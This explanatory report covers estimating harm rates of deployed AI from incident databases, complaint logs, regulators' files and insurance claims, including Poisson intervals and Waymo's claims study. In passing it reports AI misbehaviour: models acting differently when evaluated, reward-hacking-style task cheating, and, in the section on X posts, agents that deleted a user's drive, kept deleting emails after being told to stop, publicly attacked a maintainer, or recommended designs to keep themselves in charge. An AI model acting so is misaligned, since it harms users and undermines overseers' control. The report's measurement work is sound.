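# Estimating the Harm Rates of Deployed AI from Insurance Claims, Incident Databases and Complaints

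## What a harm rate is and why outside records matter

A harm rate is the number of harms an AI system causes divided by its exposure, which is the amount of use in which it could have caused them. The rate might be injuries per million miles for a self-driving car, or injured patients per thousand diagnoses for a hospital's diagnostic software. Insurers need a harm rate to price a policy, and regulators need one to judge whether a system should stay in use.

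Developers test their AI systems before release and publish many of the results. Once people use a system, evidence also comes from events such as a driver filing an insurance claim, a parent suing, or a newspaper reporting a wrongful arrest. Records of these events are third-party records if someone other than the developer or operator keeps them, even when the law requires the company to supply the reports. They are appealing because the harm is real and the developer did not choose the test. But hardly anyone set these records up to measure a rate. They include an unknown share of the harms that occurred and usually don't show how much people used the system.

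### Test evidence and outcome evidence

Testing before release can reveal problems before anyone is hurt, and the developer knows how many trials it ran, which gives the denominator for a harm rate. But most evaluations take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens when real people use a system, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. The same model can also give different outputs for the same input. And some models detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently when they do.

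Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the problem formally. Call the mix of inputs in the test Q and the mix in real use P. If a system does no harm in 520 trials drawn from Q, its harm rate on Q is probably below 0.57%. Its harm rate on P could still be anything, because the harmful inputs may be rare in Q and common in P. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how the two mixes relate, and Kaur's measurements suggest the assumption is not a safe one. Prompts within two well-known adversarial test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. (Those were ordinary queries. The test sets may sit closer to what real attackers type, and no public collection of attacks exists at the scale needed to check.)

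Test format also affects safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a difference of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety between formats, so even an honest developer can change the score by choosing the format. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

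Some harm also arises from causes outside the model. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, in which an AI system's use or failure led to harm or a credible risk of it. In one, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In a laboratory test, that would count as one false alarm among many. It became serious because no human checked the alarm before armed officers responded. Across the collection, harm appeared most often alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse, and less often alongside defects in the model. Jiao and colleagues treat this pattern as provisional because the coders agreed only moderately on which failure to assign. The pattern also describes only incidents that were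 publicly reported.

Better tests can narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. When the frequency of a behaviour later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the company's usual set of difficult prompts. In the worst miss, one form of cheating on tasks occurred in use at 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. This is probably about as good as test evidence gets at present, but the developer supplied both the data and the model that scored it. The method also measures only behaviour, and conversation logs mostly don't show whether anybody acted on a bad reply and came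 to harm.

Third-party records start with the person who was harmed. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident reports. They also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, though each database sets its own rule for what counts. The independence of these records is also limited. Journalists decide which events enter a news-based database, and one participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The developer also often holds the usage figures needed to calculate a rate.

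### The reports identity

A count of harms is a numerator, and the exposure is the denominator that turns it into a rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists what it could mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year: systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection has improved, or people simply use twice as much AI. Nobody can tell these apart from the count. One equation holds them all:

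**expected reports = exposure × true harm rate × reporting probability**

The reporting probability is the chance that an actual harm ends up in a given record. It differs between records and covers detection as well as reporting, since a harm that nobody notices is never reported. The equation assumes that each report stands for one real harm. Duplicates and false reports inflate the left-hand side, so an analyst has to remove them first.

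Suppose that in one year people hold 1 million conversations with a chatbot, 100 of them end in harm, and a fifth of those harms are reported to a complaint office. The office receives 20 reports. The next year people hold 4 million conversations and 50 per million end in harm, which makes 200 harms. The office is now better known and hears of 30% of them, so it receives 60 reports. An analyst who looked only at the reports would see them triple and conclude that the chatbot had become more harmful. But conversations have quadrupled and the reporting probability has risen by half, so the harm rate has halved (3 ÷ (4 × 1.5) = 0.5). Dividing reports by conversations without correcting for the reporting probability would show a fall from 20 to 15 per million, which is only half of the true improvement.

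*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the incident counts in Stanford's AI Index, 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as evidence that harm is accelerating and that safety assurance is falling behind deployment. The count grew 2.4-fold, but over roughly the same period ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024 to some 850 million in December 2025, according to figures gathered by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). ChatGPT's users are a poor proxy for exposure to AI as a whole. Still, if total exposure grew about as fast, the harm rate fell, unless the probability of a harm being reported dropped by 60% or more.

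Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from the harm rate for one harm, chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They defined exposure as the number of conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They defined harm as the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the rate fell from about 60% to 33%. Over the same period, the cases they matched in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mainly from news reports, rose from two to six.

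That result deserves some caution because it applies percentages that OpenAI published about its own product to every chatbot on the market. The outside record supplied only a lower bound. When the researchers simulated the calculation using rough guesses at the uncertainty, 59% of the simulations showed growing exposure with a falling rate, and about a third showed no clear pattern.

Self-driving cars allow a cleaner estimate because California requires companies to report the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the monthly number of incidents stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million autonomous miles trended downward. That decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of an improvement.

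### What a small count can support

Harms are rare next to the amount of use, and rare events arrive unevenly. The standard description is the Poisson model. If μ is the expected number of events, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

The model fits when there are many opportunities for harm, each with a tiny chance of causing it, and when one harm does not make the next more likely. The standard deviation of the count is the square root of μ. A record expected to contain 100 harms will usually contain between 90 and 110, while one expected to contain 4 will often contain 2 or 6.

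Working backwards from an observed count gives a confidence interval for the expected number of harms. Suppose a record contains 4 harms. If the expected number were 1.09, there would be a 2.5% chance of a count of 4 or more, and if it were 10.24, there would be a 2.5% chance of a count of 4 or fewer. The range between these values is the 95% confidence interval. Over many repetitions, intervals computed this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Dividing by exposure gives the interval for the rate. If the 4 harms occurred over 2 million miles, the estimated rate is 2 per million miles, with an interval from 0.55 to 5.1.

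| Harms counted | 95% interval for the expected number | As a multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 0.27 to 2.56 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.81 to 1.22 |

The rise from two self-harm cases to six in the AIID could be due to chance. If the expected number had been the same in both years, eight cases would still split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

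To follow a rate over many months, analysts put exposure inside the model:

log(expected reports) = log(exposure) + a + b × time

Here b is the trend in reports per unit of use. Statisticians call the log(exposure) term an offset. Harms often cluster, since one faulty software update can cause fifty crashes, and this clustering makes the Poisson interval too narrow. Abraham and colleagues therefore fit their deepfake data with the negative binomial, a related model that allows extra scatter.

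The numerator and denominator must also count the same thing. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model, where 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the documentation does not report how many responses were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate a user would face. The same mistake is easy to make with insurance data, because one crash can produce several claims.

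This arithmetic doesn't account for the probability that a harm is reported. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model, in which true harms follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, each is recorded with probability p, and the reports therefore follow a Poisson distribution with mean λp. An average of 1,000 harms with a 1% chance of being reported and an average of 20 with a 50% chance both give an expected count of 10 with the same variance, so the count alone can't distinguish them. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) explains that models estimating λ and p together can't determine either one without some completely reported observations or other outside information. A narrow confidence interval for reports per mile can therefore be far from the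 rate of harms per mile.

### Four questions for the same data

People bring at least four different questions to these records, and an answer to one often gets passed off as an answer to another.

To estimate the total number of harms from a count of reports, we need the absolute probability that a harm is reported. Sixty reports mean 200 harms if 30% of harms are reported and 2,000 if 3% are. Exposure is needed only to turn that total into a rate.

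It is easier to estimate whether the rate is rising than how high it is, because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If a complaint office receives reports of 3% of harms every year, its reports per conversation will follow the true trend even though it misses nearly all harms. The analyst needs to know how exposure changed and have some reason to believe that the probability of reporting stayed constant, which is doubtful in a year when chatbot lawsuits fill the news. A trend in the rate also doesn't show how many harms occur. In the self-harm estimate, the rate fell by almost half while the number of bad conversations grew to 4 million a year.

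To tell whether an AI does worse than what it replaces, we need a baseline, which is the harm rate of the people or systems that would otherwise do the job, under similar conditions and with harms about as likely to be recorded. If a database captures half of all robotaxi crashes but only a twentieth of human drivers' crashes, robotaxis will appear to crash ten times as often as equally safe human drivers. Even when both rates are accurate, they may not show what caused the harm. In Santoro's example from medicine, some patients would have done badly without the AI, so even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not show that the AI caused them. Showing that requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

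Ordinary counts help least in judging whether a disaster is possible. One reproduced catastrophic failure shows that a system is capable of it, but Kaur notes that a run of clean results is nearly as likely whether or not the system is capable of such a failure. For example, under the Poisson model, a fleet with an expected 0.1 disasters over its whole record so far has a 90% chance of showing none, and a fleet ten times safer has a 99% chance. Telling the two apart requires far more exposure, or another kind of evidence, such as near misses or an engineering analysis of how the system could fail.

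## Incident databases, complaint logs and regulators' files

Analysts count harms using files that were set up for other purposes. News-based databases collect failures so that people can learn from them, complaint offices look for fraud and defects, and courts settle disputes. Before dividing a count by exposure, it helps to know who submits the entries, whether anyone checks them, and what a single entry represents. The last of these causes the most trouble, because an entry can be one injured person, a scam with 20,000 victims, or a forecast about the price of gold.

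### Databases built from the news

Anyone can send the AIID a report, which is a source document, usually a news article. Editors attach each report to an incident ID, the database's own short summary of the event, so ten articles and a lawsuit about one crash should end up as one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They want at least one source that clearly supports the account, but they don't investigate whether the account is true, which is why many titles in the database contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

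Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that starts moving dangerously counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. A chatbot's wrong answer is also normally excluded if nobody relied on it. These rules are sensible for a library of failures, but they exclude most of the small errors that would show how often a system goes wrong. Someone also has to submit an article before the rules apply, and the AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, told TIME that not every incident journalists cover reaches the database.

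Incident numbers on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1828 by 16 November 2026. The number of live entries is probably a little lower, because editors redirect the numbers of duplicates to the entry they keep. The database has been growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incident IDs for the three months to January 2026. Atherton's spring and summer roundups counted 109 and 148. The numbers then rose by another 210 in about three and a half months.

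This curve doesn't measure harm, because the entries depend partly on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 summer entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton found reports of fake videos around the country's election, then searched the local press more closely, including older coverage. In a comparison of countries, Kosovo would appear to have a crisis mainly because of that search. New entries also often describe old events. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a case of alleged price-fixing from 2022. The totals for past years keep changing as well, a caveat that accompanies the chart in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

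The OECD's monitor, AIM, does by machine what the AIID does by hand. In OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process runs as follows:

1. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where harm could plausibly follow, and unrelated events.
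3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among an event's articles wins.
4. Another model writes a summary, compares it with the ten most similar entries already in AIM, and decides whether to merge them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event. Articles about a court ruling a year after a crash could therefore create a new incident, whereas an AIID editor would attach them to the existing one.

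The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is much larger than the AIID. It held about 19,051 entries on 16 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 2 December, an increase of about 30 a day. At that rate, AIM adds about as many entries every two months as the AIID has accumulated in total.

Many of the monitor's 19,533 entries are not harms, so the total is not the number of times AI has hurt people. Of the first 17 entries on 2 December, six were hazards. One was a warning by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets, and another was an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of a data centre in orbit.

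Filtering out the hazards doesn't fully solve the problem, because the incident label is loose too. One of the 17 entries combines two events. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network during a test in the UK. Nobody was harmed, but AIM's classifier described the test as realized harm. In the second, attackers using AI tools disrupted Canadian government services. The Canadian attack also appears to have its own entry, which would mean it is counted twice. In November the OECD's monitor also listed a 12-hour Microsoft outage as an AI incident because the company's AI assistant was among the services affected. Microsoft denied that AI had caused the failure, and the outage would probably fail the AIID's test.

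The OECD uses all AI news as a rough denominator. It points out that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage. These shares help show what the press is paying attention to, but they indicate little about harm per use, since a month of heavy reporting on AI stock prices would lower the share of incidents without making any system safer.

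The third large collection is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open public resource, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Its scope still reflects that origin, covering controversies and issues as well as incidents, so an entry need not involve a harm.

### One entry, one victim or twenty thousand

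The AI Incident Database records an event as one incident however many people it harmed. Two incidents featured on its home page in mid-November were a Taiwanese romance scam, in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and a fake video of a Slovenian surgeon advertising a parasite remedy. Another incident in the database is an accident in which an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Japan and injured no one. The database has a field for harmed parties, but it lists names and groups rather than the number of people, so an analyst who wants to count victims has to read the reports.

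Editors can't simply fix this by splitting the large entries. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the cases that gave them trouble. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, and some of their children ended up in foster care. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process, when the harm ended, or whether the scandal counts as one incident or one per family. News reports often lump together crashes of the same car model without enough detail to tell them apart. A recommendation system may harm society in ways no individual victim could detect.

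Under the October 2026 rules, AIID editors may also keep one entry for a whole disinformation campaign and separate entries for its parts if both are useful. When they do, adding up the entries counts the same events twice.

Large composite entries do more damage to a total of victims than to a total of entries. If entries arrive independently, as in the Poisson model, then

variance of total victims = expected number of entries × average of (victims per entry)²

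If a database has 100 entries, 99 with one victim each and one with 20,000, the total is 20,099 victims and the formula gives a standard deviation of about 20,000. The total depends almost entirely on whether that one gang was caught and written about in the period. A count of entries doesn't have this problem, but it gives the gang and the surgeon's video equal weight.

Merging databases fills some gaps, but an incident is still not a consistent unit of harm. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded, 1,143 (86%) came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, so the merged set mostly reflects AIM's selection of news. The researchers removed duplicates and speculative claims, and people rather than a language model assigned the codes. Even so, one entry is the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, while another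 covers all the girls at a Spanish school whose classmates had made fake nude images of them.

In Jiao and colleagues' collection, sexualization was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, four times the 79 for addiction or compulsive use. That would be the true ratio only if both harms were equally likely to be reported, and they almost certainly aren't. A fake nude image that circulates in a school draws in parents, police and reporters, while compulsive use builds up in private and may never produce an event that anyone could report. If sexualization were ten times as likely to be reported, compulsive use would actually be 2.5 times as common as sexualization.

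The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades incidents by severity, which seems a better way to make them comparable. It uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and rate each incident on 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and one incident can count under several types, so the totals for different types can't be added together.

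However, people also disagree about severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with a background in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Several language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other, which is a modest result given how little the reviewers agreed. MIT acknowledges that ten incidents is a very small test and plans a larger study.

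For now, the tracker is more useful for describing the AIID than for measuring harm in the world. For example, MIT finds that image, voice and video generators now account for about half of the reported incidents. They may cause half of the harm, or deepfakes may be reported more often because they are easy to recognise as AI and make good stories.

### Complaints

Complaint logs can include harms that would never make the news, because the people affected write the complaints themselves. The logs can also include complaints that are mistaken or motivated by a grudge, and people who don't realise that an AI system was involved won't mention it.

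In the United States, anyone can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC collects reports of fraud and bad business practices and does not verify them one by one. A search for a chatbot's name can therefore return both a customer's complaint about being unable to cancel a subscription and a parent's description of a child's delusions. Law enforcement agencies can search the complaints directly, while outsiders mostly get summary statistics or have to file a public records request. A complaint may describe a serious harm in detail, but neither the complainant nor the FTC knows how many conversations went well.

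Vehicle owners can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These complaints are also unverified, but they are better suited to estimating a rate because the form asks for the vehicle's identification number, which lets an analyst link the complaint to a model and a fleet of known size. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly for no apparent reason. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about an estimated 416,000 cars, or 0.85 complaints per thousand cars. This rate doesn't account for the miles driven with the driver-assistance system switched on, or for drivers who experienced the braking but didn't complain. By May the total had reached 758. Press coverage of the investigation, rather than a change in the cars, probably accounts for a good part of the rise.

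Many complaints about AI never reach an agency, because users post them online. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected such posts from X. They were looking for scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues a goal its developer or user doesn't share. They also accepted "scheming-related" behaviour, for which concealment or disobedience alone is enough. The search worked like this:

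| Step | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

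The scoring is better tested than MIT's severity ratings. Two experts scored 52 posts with an agreement of 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model also had instructions to pick the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error rather than scheming. Still, the total depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the score for cases with partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. A cutoff of 6 would leave 182. Some screenshots could also be faked. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected drug reactions, because the collected reports are useful even though no single one is certain.

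Most of these incidents did little or no lasting damage. In the one that scored highest, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected an AI agent's code change, and the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. In another, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. But the collection also includes an agent that recommended a design because it would keep the agent in charge, and then admitted that this was the reason. To estimate a harm rate, someone would have to go through the 698 incidents again and pick out the ones that caused harm. In many of the worst cases, it is also unclear whether the AI was scheming or had just misunderstood.

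The study's headline result is that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7, and posts combining AI with any negative reaction by 1.3, so an increase in posts about AI misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

It doesn't account for exposure, meaning how much work people gave AI agents. Over the same months, developers released several new agents and tools for running them, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework that appeared in November 2025. If people gave agents five times as much work, the rate per task did not rise. The number of posts about AI can't be used to estimate the number of tasks agents do, since one person can run agents all day and post nothing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that estimating how prone models are to scheming would require the total number of interactions, which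 they don't have.

The study does establish that most of the incidents it collected did not make the news, since the AIID contained only a small fraction of them. Both collections include an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop, and the entries apparently describe the same event. The user was a director of AI alignment at Meta, which may have helped the incident get news coverage.

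### Regulators' files and court records

Companies must file some incident reports even if nobody complains. These reports are the closest thing to a systematic count of AI incidents, and they are required mainly for medical devices and cars.

The AIID's summer batch included the case of a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly in part because of an AI-enabled navigation system. The entry appeared three years after the operation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of such events in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn of, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm, and the FDA warns against using the database on its own to calculate how often events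 occur.

Like the AIID, MAUDE lacks a consistent unit for counting. A manufacturer and a hospital may each report the same injury, and for some devices the FDA lets manufacturers combine many similar malfunctions into one summary report. An analyst also has to work out which reports concern AI, usually by matching device names against the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices. Even then, a report may concern a fault unrelated to the AI, such as a cracked cable. Unreported AI errors are a bigger problem. If the software and the radiologist both overlook a tumour, nothing has visibly malfunctioned, so probably nobody will file a report. MAUDE is therefore likely to capture malfunctions better than incorrect AI outputs. It also doesn't record how many times doctors used each device.

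Incident data are better for self-driving cars because a crash is hard to miss. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision that causes any property damage, injury or death, within ten days and regardless of fault. Most of these collisions are too minor to make the news. The companies also report their test miles, so, unusually, the numerator and denominator of the crash rate come from the same source. But the mileage reports were designed for testing, so when a company moves to a commercial service, an analyst has to check that the crashes and miles still cover the same driving. Dividing commercial crashes by test miles could make a growing service look increasingly dangerous.

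Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators nationwide to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window prevents companies from avoiding a report by having the system hand over control just before the crash. A report therefore doesn't show that the system was driving at impact or that it was at fault.

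Three features of the order complicate calculating a crash rate. NHTSA publishes the crashes without the miles driven, so the mileage has to come from another source. Several companies, such as the carmaker and the operator of the service, may report the same crash. And a company whose cars transmit data automatically learns of many crashes that a competitor would learn about only if a customer called, which makes the competitor look safer. This difference affects ordinary cars with driver assistance more than robotaxis, whose operators monitor them closely.

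NHTSA has also changed the order several times. The third amendment, in force since June 2025, raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes, so a fall in reports after that date could come from the rule change alone. Analysts can correct for this by applying the narrower definition to all years, or by comparing only crashes that were reportable throughout, such as fatal ones.

Court records are the most thoroughly examined, but they are also the most selective, because a lawsuit needs a victim with a lawyer and a defendant worth suing. Paeth and colleagues mention the Database of AI Litigation, one of several collections that focus on one kind of record. The claims in a lawsuit are allegations until a court rules, and many cases settle first. A lawsuit may concern a single death or a class of millions, and the same event may lead to a dozen suits. Court proceedings can still produce excellent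 evidence, because they can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents. This is often the only way outsiders learn what the system did.

Invented citations are an exception, because the harm occurs in court. Lawyers ask a chatbot for precedents, the chatbot makes some up, and the opposing side or the judge can't find them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that involve invented material, and the AIID has many similar cases. The reporting probability should be unusually high, since opponents have every reason to check. But it isn't 100%. One AIID entry concerns an Indian company-law tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents itself. Court filings can also be counted in principle, but nobody knows how many of them lawyers wrote with AI, so even here the rate per AI-assisted filing can't be calculated.

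The table sets out what each record can add to an estimate. Only the California file comes with any measure of exposure.

| Record | What one entry is | What it can contribute | What stands in the way of a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged event with any number of victims | Evidence that a kind of harm occurs, with sources | Entries depend on news coverage and on what editors research |
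| OECD AIM | A cluster of news articles about a harm or possible harm | Early signs of new kinds of harm worldwide | Hazards, duplicates and loose labels |
| AIAAIC | An incident or a controversy | Cases missing from the other two | An entry need not involve harm |
| MIT tracker | An AIID entry with severity ratings | Rough grouping by type and severity | Human reviewers agree poorly on severity |
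| FTC complaints | One person's unverified account | Harms that never reach the news | Unknown share of victims complain |
| NHTSA complaints | One owner's unverified account | Complaints per car of a given model | No miles with the system on; publicity brings in more complaints |
| Posts on X | A behaviour documented by a screenshot or shared chat | Early signs of how AI agents misbehave | No count of agent tasks; many entries without harm |
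| MAUDE | A report, sometimes covering many malfunctions | Deaths and injuries linked to a named device | No count of uses; wrong outputs may go unreported |
| California DMV reports | A collision, however small | Crashes per test mile | One state; crashes and miles must cover the same driving |
| Standing General Order | One company's report of a crash | National crash counts by severity | No miles; repeat reports; changing thresholds |
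| Court databases | A lawsuit or a decision | Detailed evidence about cause | Few harms lead to a suit, and many suits settle |

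## Insurance and liability claims

Insurers record exposure, which nearly all incident databases and complaint records lack. They know how many cars they covered and for how long, and an adjuster investigates each claim before they pay. Researchers have used claims to calculate a harm rate for one self-driving company, Waymo, and compared it with the rate for human drivers. Nobody has published anything similar for chatbots or AI agents, mostly because of how insurance works.

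### From a crash to a data point

Suppose a robotaxi turns across a cyclist's path, and the cyclist falls, breaks a wrist and wrecks the bicycle. The cyclist can claim against the operator's liability insurance, which pays for harm that the policyholder does to other people. The bicycle falls under property damage liability and the wrist under bodily injury liability, so one crash can produce two claims. An adjuster collects statements, photographs and sensor recordings, and assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. The insurer sets aside money for the expected cost of the claim. This amount is called the case reserve, and the insurer revises it as medical bills arrive. A claim closes when the insurer pays, or without payment if the adjuster finds that the operator wasn't responsible or the cyclist stops pursuing it.

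An analyst has to decide which claims to count. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) counted those that had closed with a liability payment or seemed likely to. This rule removes groundless claims, but it makes the count of open claims partly a forecast. Payment also doesn't prove responsibility, since an insurer may settle a weak claim when fighting it would cost more. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the study, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric" because there can be reasons for a payout other than responsibility.

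Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers, summarise the files with two numbers:

**claim frequency = number of claims ÷ exposure**

**claim severity = total cost of claims ÷ number of claims**

Multiplying frequency by severity gives the expected cost per mile, which an insurer's premiums have to cover. A safety analyst mostly wants the frequency, but in that measure a bruise and a death each count as one injury claim. Severity only partly fixes this because it is measured in money, and the cost of a broken wrist depends on local medical prices and on whether the injured person hires a lawyer. Di Lillo and colleagues didn't grade injuries because their claims data recorded costs rather than medical outcomes.

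Claims also arrive late. Someone with a sore neck may wait months before seeing a lawyer, and California generally gives injured people two years to sue. A count taken soon after the crashes is therefore too low. Actuaries call the missing claims "incurred but not reported" and usually estimate them from how the counts for earlier years grew as late claims came in.

Suppose an insurer knows of 40 claims from 2025 by the end of that year. For earlier years, the number of known claims grew by 25% in the second year, grew by another 4% in the third, and then stopped growing. The estimated final count for 2025 is therefore 40 × 1.25 × 1.04 = 52. If the cars drove 20 million miles in 2025, the estimated claim frequency is 2.6 per million miles, compared with 2.0 from the raw count.

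This correction, known as the chain ladder, works only if new claims arrive at the same pace as old ones did. A new technology has no earlier years of claims to show that pace, and the pattern for human drivers may not fit. Di Lillo and colleagues expected few late claims against Waymo because its cars detect collisions promptly, whereas an insurer may not hear of a human driver's crash for weeks. That seems right for property damage but is less convincing for injuries, because the car can't detect a passenger's neck pain and the claimant decides when to file.

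### The Waymo and Swiss Re studies

Swiss Re is a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, so it has claims data on a very large number of human drivers. It has worked with Waymo since 2022, according to Waymo's announcement of the 2023 results. The baseline in that first study came from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles between 2016 and 2021, and covered private cars whose owners lived in the zip codes where Waymo operated. Insurers count years of cover rather than miles, so the researchers converted years to miles using official estimates of how far the average car travels. They tried two sets of estimates and used the one that gave the lower human claim rate, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

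| Who drove the Waymo cars | Miles | Injury claims per million miles (human baseline) | Property claims per million miles (human baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, with nobody behind the wheel | 3.87 million | 0.00 (1.11) | 0.78 (3.26) |
| The AI, with a trained employee ready to take over | 35.2 million | 0.09 (1.09) | 0.17 (3.17) |
| A trained employee, with the AI off | 14.4 million | 0.55 (1.01) | 2.22 (3.34) |

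The baselines differ between rows because each kind of driving had its own mix of miles in San Francisco and Phoenix.

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. At the human rate, 3.87 million miles would produce 4.3 injury claims on average, and under the Poisson model a count of zero would occur 1.4% of the time. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.95 claims per million miles, only 14% below the human rate. The researchers counted only claims filed by 1 August 2023 but included crashes up to that day. If victims had not yet filed one in seven of the eventual injury claims from those miles, the upper end of the interval would reach the human rate.

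The property damage result was clearer. The rate of 0.78 claims per million miles (interval 0.16 to 2.27) is based on 3 claims, compared with about 12.6 expected at the baseline rate.

The last row is a rough control. When Waymo's employees drove by hand, they had a third fewer property claims than the human baseline, so something other than the AI was lowering the rate, perhaps their training, the routes, the condition of the cars or the way Waymo handled claims. Some of these advantages probably carry over to the driverless cars. The driverless cars still had a lower claim rate than the employees, but they had only 3 claims. If the two had been equally safe, a result at least this favourable to the AI would have occurred about 4% of the time.

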